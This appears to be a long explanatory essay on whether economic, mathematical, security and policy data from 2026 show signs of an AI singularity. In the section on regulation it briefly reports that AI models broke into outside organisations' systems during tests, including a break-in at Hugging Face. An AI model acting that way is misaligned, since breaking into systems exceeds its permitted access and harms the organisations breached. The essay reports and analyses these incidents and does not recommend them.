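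However, Nasdaq found that nearly half of the growth in solo applications came from industries that use a lot of AI. Applications since February mostly fit this pattern. By June, they had risen 18% in the information industry and 11% in professional services, compared with 7% overall, though they fell 2% in finance. AI has probably helped more people start businesses alone, but the effect is much smaller than Stripe's figures suggest.

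Economists disagree about whether the number of firms that plan to hire is also growing. Nasdaq found applications from likely employers largely flat, while Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that the Bank of America Institute found a 15.1% rise in the year to January. Much depends on the definition of a likely employer. The Census Bureau's broad category includes every corporation and every business in certain industries, such as restaurants, and in January 2026 the bureau removed internet sellers from it. The narrower count of applicants who give a date for their first wages is easier to interpret. It fell from 38,257 in November 2025 to 36,647 in March, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Applications with Planned Wages*, and was lower still in June.

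A discussion at the Hoover Institution explains why AI might produce firms without employees. The economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because buying everything on the market is costly. A founder who contracts out bookkeeping has to find a bookkeeper, agree a price and check the work, and past a certain point it is cheaper to employ one. If an AI agent keeps the books, the founder doesn't have to do either.

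Start-ups that do hire are hiring slightly fewer people. The payroll company Gusto found that in industries suited to AI, firms founded in 2024 had about 6% fewer employees after a year than those founded in 2023 (Gusto's *Leaner Startups, More Founders*). These industries therefore need about 6% more start-ups to employ the same number of people. The financial firm Citadel roughly estimates that the extra start-ups now make up for the smaller teams, according to PYMNTS's *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs*.

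Even a large rise in one-person firms would hardly show in national output. At 500,000 applications a month, a 20% rise amounts to about a million extra a year. Suppose every one of them became a business, and each founder produced $30,000 a year more than in their old job. That would add

1,000,000 × $30,000 = $30 billion,

or 0.1% of a $30 trillion economy.

### Building AI and using it

The American economy grew at an annualised rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, Axios reported on 25 November in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. Output rose by about 1.1% in the quarter itself. This growth is fast, but according to official estimates at the time, the economy had grown about as fast in the third quarter of 2025. A single good quarter is also weak evidence of a trend.

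The government had raised its estimate partly because of investment in AI and partly because of consumer spending. Investment in AI counts towards gross domestic product (GDP) as soon as the builders do the work, whether or not anyone benefits from the result. If a company spends $100 billion on data centres this year, including $60 billion on imported chips, it adds $40 billion to GDP. If it spends the same amount next year, it adds nothing to growth, and if it spends half as much, it reduces growth, even though the first data centres are then running and its customers have more AI than before.

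A boom in building can therefore look like an economic singularity for a while and then reverse. In October, the IMF warned that concentrated holdings and borrowed money could magnify losses if AI investment or profits disappoint, according to EconoTimes.

The gains from using AI should appear in *productivity*, the output from an hour of work. In *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that productivity grew 2.1% over the year to the third quarter. This is close to the average since the Second World War and at the low end of the range for the past two years. Productivity is an imperfect measure of AI use, since new machines also raise it and it misses much of what people get from AI for free. But if AI were already transforming ordinary work across the economy, one would expect to see it in these figures.

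The change in workers' share of income is more striking. Pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to the International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*. 2026 is on course to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929.

A falling share would be expected if machines were replacing workers, but the share had been falling for decades before AI could do much office work, and a drop from just above half to just below it is small. The figure also counts only employees' pay. If a million people left $60,000 jobs to work for themselves and earned the same, the share would fall by 0.2 percentage points without a machine replacing anyone. A boom in solo firms could therefore cause some of the decline.

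The evidence on young workers is mixed. In August 2026, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in *No Widespread Displacement* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In October, the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*.

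### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus had proposed a more systematic way to look for a singularity in economic statistics. His 2021 paper, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, described two ways computing might make growth accelerate without limit.

One works through what people buy. Suppose productivity grows by 10% a year in information goods and 1% in everything else. If information goods make up a tenth of spending, average growth is

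0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.9%.

If information goods rise to half of spending, average growth is 5.5%, and it approaches 10% as their share nears 100%. But if people respond to cheaper information by spending more on restaurants and nursing, the share spent on information falls, and so does average growth. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

The other works through production. If computers and software can replace workers easily enough, companies keep adding more of both, and output is no longer tied to the number of people. Capital's share of income then rises towards 100%. Wages also grow faster and faster in this model, because each worker has ever more capital to work with.

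Nordhaus checked the statistics for the signs that each route should produce. Most were missing, and the two he found were changing so slowly that he concluded the singularity was not near. No full update with 2026 data seems to have appeared, but the national figures are enough for a partial one.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's finding | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards information goods | No | Consumer spending data would allow an update |
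| Productivity growth speeds up | No | No: 2.1% over the year |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, slowly | Yes, slowly: employees' share is at a record low |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No | Full-year figures due in 2027 |
| Computers and software make up more of all capital | Yes, slowly | Full-year figures due in 2027 |
| Wage growth speeds up | No | Probably not |

The entry for wages follows from the other figures. Average hourly pay grows about as fast as productivity if labour's share stays constant, and more slowly if the share falls. Productivity rose 2.1% and labour's share fell, so hourly pay relative to the price of what workers produce must have risen by less than about 2.1%.

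The two signs that must wait for the 2027 figures are the most likely to change, because companies are buying so many chips and servers that both could look very different for 2026. But the change would mainly reflect the building of AI, since unused data centres would raise both signs as much as busy ones. Productivity is harder to inflate this way, so it deserves the most weight.

### The $44 trillion scenario

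When Clark told the IMF that American output could reach $44 trillion by 2030, he was citing the most extreme of three scenarios from his own company. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) describe all three in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* and write, "we attach no probabilities to them". Peter McCrory, a co-author, said the scenarios were "not predetermined", according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

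They divide the economy into tasks, such as reviewing a contract. For each scenario, they choose how many tasks AI can do, how often people use it for them, and how much more productive it makes the work. They also choose how often AI replaces the worker instead of assisting. The rest follows from the model. The table gives the results for the start of 2030, with the dollar figures, at 2025 prices, from Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*

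| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI does | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity on those tasks | 1.35 times | 1.57 times | 2.2 times |
| Share of AI's tasks done without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| Growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
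| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The authors assume growth of 2% a year without AI. Dividing $44.4 trillion by 1.324 gives a baseline of about $33.5 trillion, and the other two scenarios imply the same baseline, so the figures are consistent. Labour's share starts at 60% rather than just under half because the authors use a broader conventional estimate. The 2026 statistic therefore doesn't mean the economy is already close to the extreme scenario.

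EconoTimes' *Anthropic Warns AI Could Transform US Economy by 2030* (2026) calculates that getting from $30 trillion to $44 trillion in four years takes growth of about 10% a year. This is right as an average, but growth in the extreme scenario keeps rising, and reaches 15.4% in the last year. At that rate, compounded once a year, output doubles in

ln 2 / ln 1.154 ≈ 4.8 years.

Anthropic gives a doubling time of 4.5 years because the paper expresses growth in logarithms (ln 2 / 0.154 ≈ 4.5). Its 15.4% is equivalent to ordinary growth of about 16.7% a year. Growth that fast has never happened before. Even the 5.4% growth in the substantial scenario is higher than the 4.7% of 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom.

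Forecasters have usually expected much less growth than the extreme scenario, which adds more than 13 percentage points in its last year. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists a Goldman Sachs forecast of 1.5 extra percentage points a year and one of 2.8 points from three academic economists.

### Where the extra output comes from

To a first approximation, AI raises the efficiency of the whole economy by labour's initial share of income, times the share of tasks AI does, times the saving on each task. In the extreme scenario this is

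0.6 × 0.30 × 0.80 ≈ 14%,

where 0.80 is the natural logarithm of the 2.2-fold productivity gain. Korinek and colleagues' exact figure is 13.4%. Most of the remaining rise in GDP depends on the country having 56% more capital than it would have had without AI. If capital responds less to the higher returns, the gain in GDP falls from 32% to 21%. The average wage then ends up 9% below its path without AI instead of 10% above it.

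Clark used the $44 trillion to illustrate what a billion virtual scientists could do for growth, but very little of it comes from science. Nearly all the growth before 2030 comes from AI doing office work that people already do. Even in the extreme scenario, the economy's stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger by 2030 than it would have been otherwise. Under the paper's assumptions, research spending rises with GDP, by about 28% on a logarithmic scale, and ideas eventually rise by about 0.35 times as much, or 10%. Most of that increase comes decades later.

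The paper describes its estimate of the effect on science as probably a lower bound, because it leaves out some of the ways in which research and automation can feed each other. Its model can't produce a singularity, and includes recursive self-improvement only through the assumption that AI gets better quickly. The scenario therefore shows what a very capable AI might do to the economy by 2030, but it is not evidence that such an AI will exist by then. Clark, who helped direct the project, could have made his case about science more directly with a different model.

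### The slowest essential tasks

Many economists doubt that growth could reach 15%, because some essential tasks stay slow. Whether this matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily buyers replace one kind of work with another when their relative prices change. Tasks are complements when the elasticity is below 1, as with building design and bricklaying, where a cheaper design doesn't let a developer use fewer bricklayers. They are substitutes when it is above 1, and buyers can then switch to whichever has become cheaper.

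The table models a simple economy in which people do all the work until AI takes over 30% of it. It shows how many times larger output becomes as that 30% gets cheaper.

| Cost of AI's tasks compared with before | Output if the elasticity is 0.5 | Output if the elasticity is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| One tenth | 1.6 times | 3.7 times |
| One hundredth | 1.9 times | 31 times |
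| Nothing | 2.0 times | No limit |

The two columns are almost the same at first and diverge sharply later, so an early boom would not be enough to tell which economy one was in. With an elasticity of 0.5, free AI doubles output once, and after that growth depends on the other 70% of tasks. With an elasticity of 2, output has no limit, which is the kind of economy Nordhaus was looking for.

Korinek and colleagues use 0.5. They note that estimates range from below 1 to above it, and that Jones, in other work with Christopher Tonetti, assumes an even lower value. The paper also leaves out any rapid progress in robots, so in its scenarios AI can't do construction, care or most other physical work. Good robots would weaken the objection considerably, because they would speed up the slow tasks too. But somebody would have to build enormous numbers of them, and the scenarios stop at 2030, largely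 because of this uncertainty.

IMF staff were more cautious than Clark in a note published in April 2026, six months before he spoke at the IMF's meetings. As EconoTimes summarises it, they expect the gains to depend on how widely people adopt AI, which depends on energy, data centres, institutions and how organisations change. Firms and countries that are ready for AI may gain more than others, and the effects on workers may be uneven. This is close to the diffusion argument, but the IMF staff add physical limits such as electricity, which could hold back even companies eager to use AI.

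Anthropic reports that some of the economists who reviewed its scenarios considered the extreme one a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what is already visible. More than one argued that AI could speed up technological progress by more than the model allows. Some also questioned whether occupations exposed to AI will shrink at all. If AI makes legal advice much cheaper, for instance, people may buy so much more of it that the country needs as many lawyers as before.

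### How soon the statistics could tell

The current figures can't decide between the three scenarios. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026, AI could do about 14% of the economy's tasks and people used it for about a tenth of those cases, or 1.4% of all tasks. With the productivity gain from the substantial scenario, the total effect so far is

0.6 × 0.014 × 0.35 ≈ 0.3%.

Productivity often changes by more than that from one year to the next for unrelated reasons. An ordinary growth rate of 2.1% is therefore evidence that a singularity has not already transformed the economy, but it is hardly any evidence against one doing so by 2030.

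The extreme scenario requires AI to do about 21 times as much of the economy's work by January 2030 as it did in mid-2026. The authors expect GDP to differ little between the scenarios until after 2027, but the share of work that AI does should differ sooner. They assume growth curves that would bring that share to about 1.9% by mid-2027 in the modest scenario, 2.8% in the substantial one and 4.5% in the extreme one. They based their starting estimate on records of how people use Claude and on a Census Bureau survey of firms, so collecting both again in 2027 would be an easy early test.

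## Are people keeping up?

*Fortune*'s working definition of the singularity depends on whether people can keep up with change. To keep up, they have to understand what AI discovers, repair the weaknesses it exposes and make rules for it in time. Each of these tasks works like a queue. If 100 items arrive each month and people deal with 60, the queue grows by 40 a month. If AI then doubles both rates, 200 items arrive, people deal with 120, and the queue grows by 80 a month. AI therefore shortens a queue only if it speeds up people's work more than it speeds up arrivals.

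### Correct and understood

A computer can check whether a proof is correct, that is, whether every step follows from earlier ones. Understanding a proof means knowing why the theorem is true, which idea the proof depends on, and where else that idea might be useful.

For example, the first *n* odd numbers always add up to *n*², as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. One proof has two steps. The rule holds for *n* = 1, and adding the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, turns *n*² into *n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)². A reader can accept both steps without seeing why squares are involved. A picture explains it better. Three dots in an L-shape around a single dot make a 2-by-2 square, and five more dots in a larger L make a 3-by-3 square. Someone who has seen this might well wonder whether cubes follow a similar pattern.

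In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) recalls working on something similar when he was about 11. He was trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by studying the gaps between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have gaps of 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the gaps between those are 6 and 6. He discovered that repeatedly taking the gaps between *n*th powers always leads to a constant. He didn't prove the theorem, but when his teachers reached the subject years later, he understood it much better than he otherwise would have.

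On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, declared that AI companies were putting this kind of learning at risk. Their statement, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, describes solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. The proxy used to work because solving a famous problem was a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the solution until, ideally, it could go into a textbook. Companies that treat famous problems as a benchmark often rush to announce solutions without isolating the new ideas or citing earlier work properly. By 16 September, more than 7,200 people had signed the statement, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026).

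The medallists also point out that mathematicians often give students problems to develop their skills. Experts quoted in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) expect graduate students to suffer most from the upheaval. If fewer students train as mathematicians, fewer people will be able to make sense of what AI produces, so the queue could grow even if AI produced no more than it does now.

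Gowers agrees that there is a crisis but did not sign. He objects to treating understanding as everyone's main goal. Some mathematicians, himself included, mostly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that. For them, a solution that nobody understands is still very valuable, though it doesn't help them solve the next problem.

### How long a proof takes to digest

OpenAI's October papers allow a rough comparison of how fast AI produces results and how fast people can understand them. Leech and colleagues report that the results took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each. Kahn writes that it will take months, perhaps even years, to work through and understand the proofs.

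One paper proves the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which problems are hard for computers to solve even approximately. The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz studied the proof closely with GPT-6 Astra and several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture. Just over three weeks after the release, she was giving talks on the proof. Aaronson writes in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category* that she probably understood it by then as well as anyone.

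Suppose four experts each spent three 40-hour weeks on the proof. That is

4 × 3 × 40 = 480 hours,

or 160 times the average three hours of computing. The experts surely had other work to do, and the model may have needed more than three hours for such a famous problem. But even with half the human time and twice the computing, people would have spent 40 times as long as the machine. This fits Clark's estimate of tens or hundreds of times.

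At 480 hours each, all 372 results would take about 180,000 hours, or roughly 100 years of full-time work for one person. A thousand mathematicians could in theory do that in five or six weeks, but only a few people know enough about each problem to start quickly, and other AI companies are releasing results too.

Bad writing slows readers down further. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, said a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin" (theHigherGeometer, 2026). OpenAI also published the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. For the rest, readers can't see what the model tried and abandoned, although people often learn from such attempts why a proof has the form it does.

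Some papers may be superseded before anyone reads them. Alpöge's proof of the full Riemann hypothesis superseded OpenAI's 199-page partial result in less than seven weeks, so anyone who only needs the best error limit can skip the earlier paper. But this pace also makes careful study less attractive, because a stronger proof might appear during the two months a mathematician spends studying one.

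### Twice as many papers to review

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of the last two years, according to its *Explaining the New Policies*. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list contains 1,665.

The programme committee has 99 members. If three members read each paper, each member has to read about 50 papers, compared with 24 for 800 submissions. The deadline was 2 November and STOC promises decisions by 1 February, so each member has 13 weeks and must read nearly four papers a week. Outside reviewers take on some of this work.

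The committee's main concern is that AI has made it much easier to solve an important open problem without understanding the problem, the field or the reasons for caring about it. It worries about talks whose speakers can't answer basic questions about their own papers. It therefore adopted several experimental rules:

- Each author can submit at most five papers.
- Authors must be human, give their names and make their papers public.
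- Every submission needs a 20–30 minute video in which an author explains the work.
- Authors and reviewers may use language models, but have to disclose how.

The video requirement tests whether authors understand their paper, separately from whether the paper is correct. It also adds to the work, because the videos together last between 555 and about 830 hours. One person watching 40 hours a week would need at least 14 weeks, longer than the whole review period. Reviewers don't have to watch them all, and the committee expects the videos to help mainly when someone suspects that the authors don't understand their paper.

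Submissions doubled despite the limit of five, so much of the growth probably comes from more people submitting rather than a few people submitting dozens each. The increase is larger at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, which received 12,000 submissions for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. The amount worth understanding may not have tripled, because STOC's committee expects AI to produce many more mediocre papers. Somebody still has to read far enough into those papers to recognise that they are mediocre.

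### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

In software security, the queue is the flaws that people have found but not yet fixed. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that the number of flaws recorded in 2026 passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. That is about 9,500 a month, up from fewer than 4,200 the year before. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

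These flaws were usually in the software before anyone recorded them, so finding them is a chance to make it safer. But maintainers then have to confirm each report, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and release it, and users have to install it. AI can help a great deal with checking reports and writing fixes, but a business that puts off updates until the weekend may still do so.

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found. A critical review by VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Only

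217 / (217 + 4,866) ≈ 4%

had a confirmed fix. The real share may be higher, since some reports are probably recent and maintainers may have fixed flaws that the ledger doesn't yet mark. Even so, the gap is too large for paperwork alone to be a likely explanation.

Large companies can clear flaws much faster. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). Microsoft can pay people to do this work and already has a system for sending updates to its customers, while many smaller projects have neither.

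The best evidence against alarm is that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, a share that Clubic reports has hardly changed. At that rate, attackers would exploit about 1,400 of 100,000 flaws, compared with fewer than 700 of fewer than 50,000 in 2025. Known exploited flaws rose by 10% in the first half of the year, much less than this calculation implies. Attackers do seem to be exploiting more flaws, but the danger has grown much less than the number of recorded flaws.

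A serious emergency in October also ended better than many people had feared. An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which researchers had found in audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word had leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Five days after the release, attackers had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

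People did keep up in this case, with some disruption. But PHP's flaws got so much attention because they threatened a large part of the web at once. Website owners can't respond as urgently to each of the thousands of flaws in Anthropic's ledger, and most probably don't need it. Maintainers have to work out which ones do, which also takes time.

### Rules that arrive after the models

AI models have also broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic describes four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). OpenAI disclosed a break-in at Hugging Face days before Altman announced the singularity, and said that security and safety "must keep pace with rapidly advancing capabilities", ABC News reported.

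Lawmakers have little time to respond to each new model. ABC News reports that in April, Anthropic decided not to release Mythos because people could use it to get past cybersecurity protections across the internet. By June, the company had made an equally powerful model available to some customers. In November, it introduced Mythos 5.2. Mythos 5 came between the original and 5.2, so there were at least two new versions in about seven months.

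Congress is much slower. By 4 December, its members had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

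A new Congress takes over in January 2027. If it passed the SAFE AI Act immediately and the president signed it the same day, most of its measures would start in July 2028. At its recent pace, Anthropic would release about five more versions during those 18 months.

Version numbers are a poor measure, since a company can call a small improvement a new version. Epoch AI's index is better. At its recent trend of 14 points a year, the best score would rise by

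14 × 1.5 = 21 points

before the measures started. That is more than the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

July 2028 is also about when AI will be able to do months-long research projects, if Chan and colleagues' tentative extrapolations are right. Clark thinks full recursive self-improvement is more likely to become possible in 2027. If he is right, even this unrealistically quick law would come too late for the start of the process Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare for.

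The real timetable is likely to be longer. After the midterm elections, Transformer wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. But President Trump would still have to sign it, and Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

Governments can act sooner if they accept weaker measures. ABC News reports that Trump signed an executive order in June asking AI companies to share their products with the federal government for evaluation before a wider release. The order needed no vote in Congress, but a request is much weaker than a law. Smaller institutions can also make binding rules quickly, as STOC did for its conference within a year. The 99 members of its committee still needed intense debates and a vote, even though they had far more in common than members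 of Congress do.

Some mathematicians hope their experience will persuade governments to act faster. In September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president about the speed of AI development. Green (2026) argued in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* that mathematicians can see the speed for themselves and don't have to rely on the companies' word. This gives their warning about speed some weight, though they aren't necessarily experts on how to regulate AI.

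### Relying on what nobody understands

In Proofs and Prompts, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, responds to the medallists by arguing that people have always used knowledge they don't personally understand. He writes that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested. For example, the classification of finite simple groups, which sorts the basic building blocks of symmetry, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. He calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". Cowen (2026), in *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, makes a similar point about his own subject, economics. He finds it disturbing that fewer economists may carry its main ideas in their heads, but still expects enormous benefits from AI.

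Nguyen is right that people can safely use some things without understanding them. Patients took aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it works, because they could tell that it relieved pain. Similarly, once a computer has checked a proof, a mathematician can build on the theorem without knowing why it is true, provided the formal statement means what people think it means.

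But somebody had understood each part of the classification of finite simple groups, even if nobody had absorbed the whole. Other mathematicians could ask those people for help and apply the ideas to new problems. With a machine-written proof, there may be nobody to ask. The practical uses that Aaronson expects from OpenAI's papers depend on people understanding the ideas first. If that never happens, AI will have to find those uses too, or people will go without them.

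AI can already help with understanding, as it did for Moshkovitz's group. It is also getting better at turning ordinary proofs into a form that a computer can check, which Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes as changing mathematics. This makes checking faster, but a machine-checked proof can be harder to read than the original, and mathematicians need good explanations to understand it. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich who also responded to the medallists, sees no reason to assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems without improving in other ways. If future models explain proofs as well as the best lecturers, an expert might need 50 hours instead of the 480 assumed in the example above.

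That would still be slower than producing the proof, and a person can only read and think for so many hours a day. The models that explain better will probably prove more theorems as well. The lag in understanding is therefore growing, and people are unlikely to close it by trying to understand everything, but they can choose better what to study. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, wants universities to give a compelling new explanation the academic credit they have given a new proof. Doğan adds that mathematicians themselves built institutions that reward producing papers. If universities also rewarded explanations, more people would spend their time on that part of the work, which AI has made scarce.

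The lag in repair is growing too, at least where maintainers have little help, but it is the lag most likely to shrink. Programmers can test the fix for most software flaws by checking whether an attack still works. The same models that find flaws can write and test many of the repairs, and a given model will eventually run out of old flaws that it can find. Better models will find more, and programmers will keep adding flawed code, so maintainers can't expect the reports to stop. But if AI companies paid for repairs as readily as they pay for searches, the queue could start to shrink within months.

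AI helps least with making rules. It can draft a bill in minutes, but it can't persuade a senator's voters or hire the evaluators a new regulator needs. Rulemaking is also falling further behind, since there is no binding federal law and a new model comes out every few months. But one law can cover many future cases at once, unlike a proof or a software fix. The MONITOR Act, for example, would make a company wait for approval before releasing each new advanced model, no matter how quickly the company built it.
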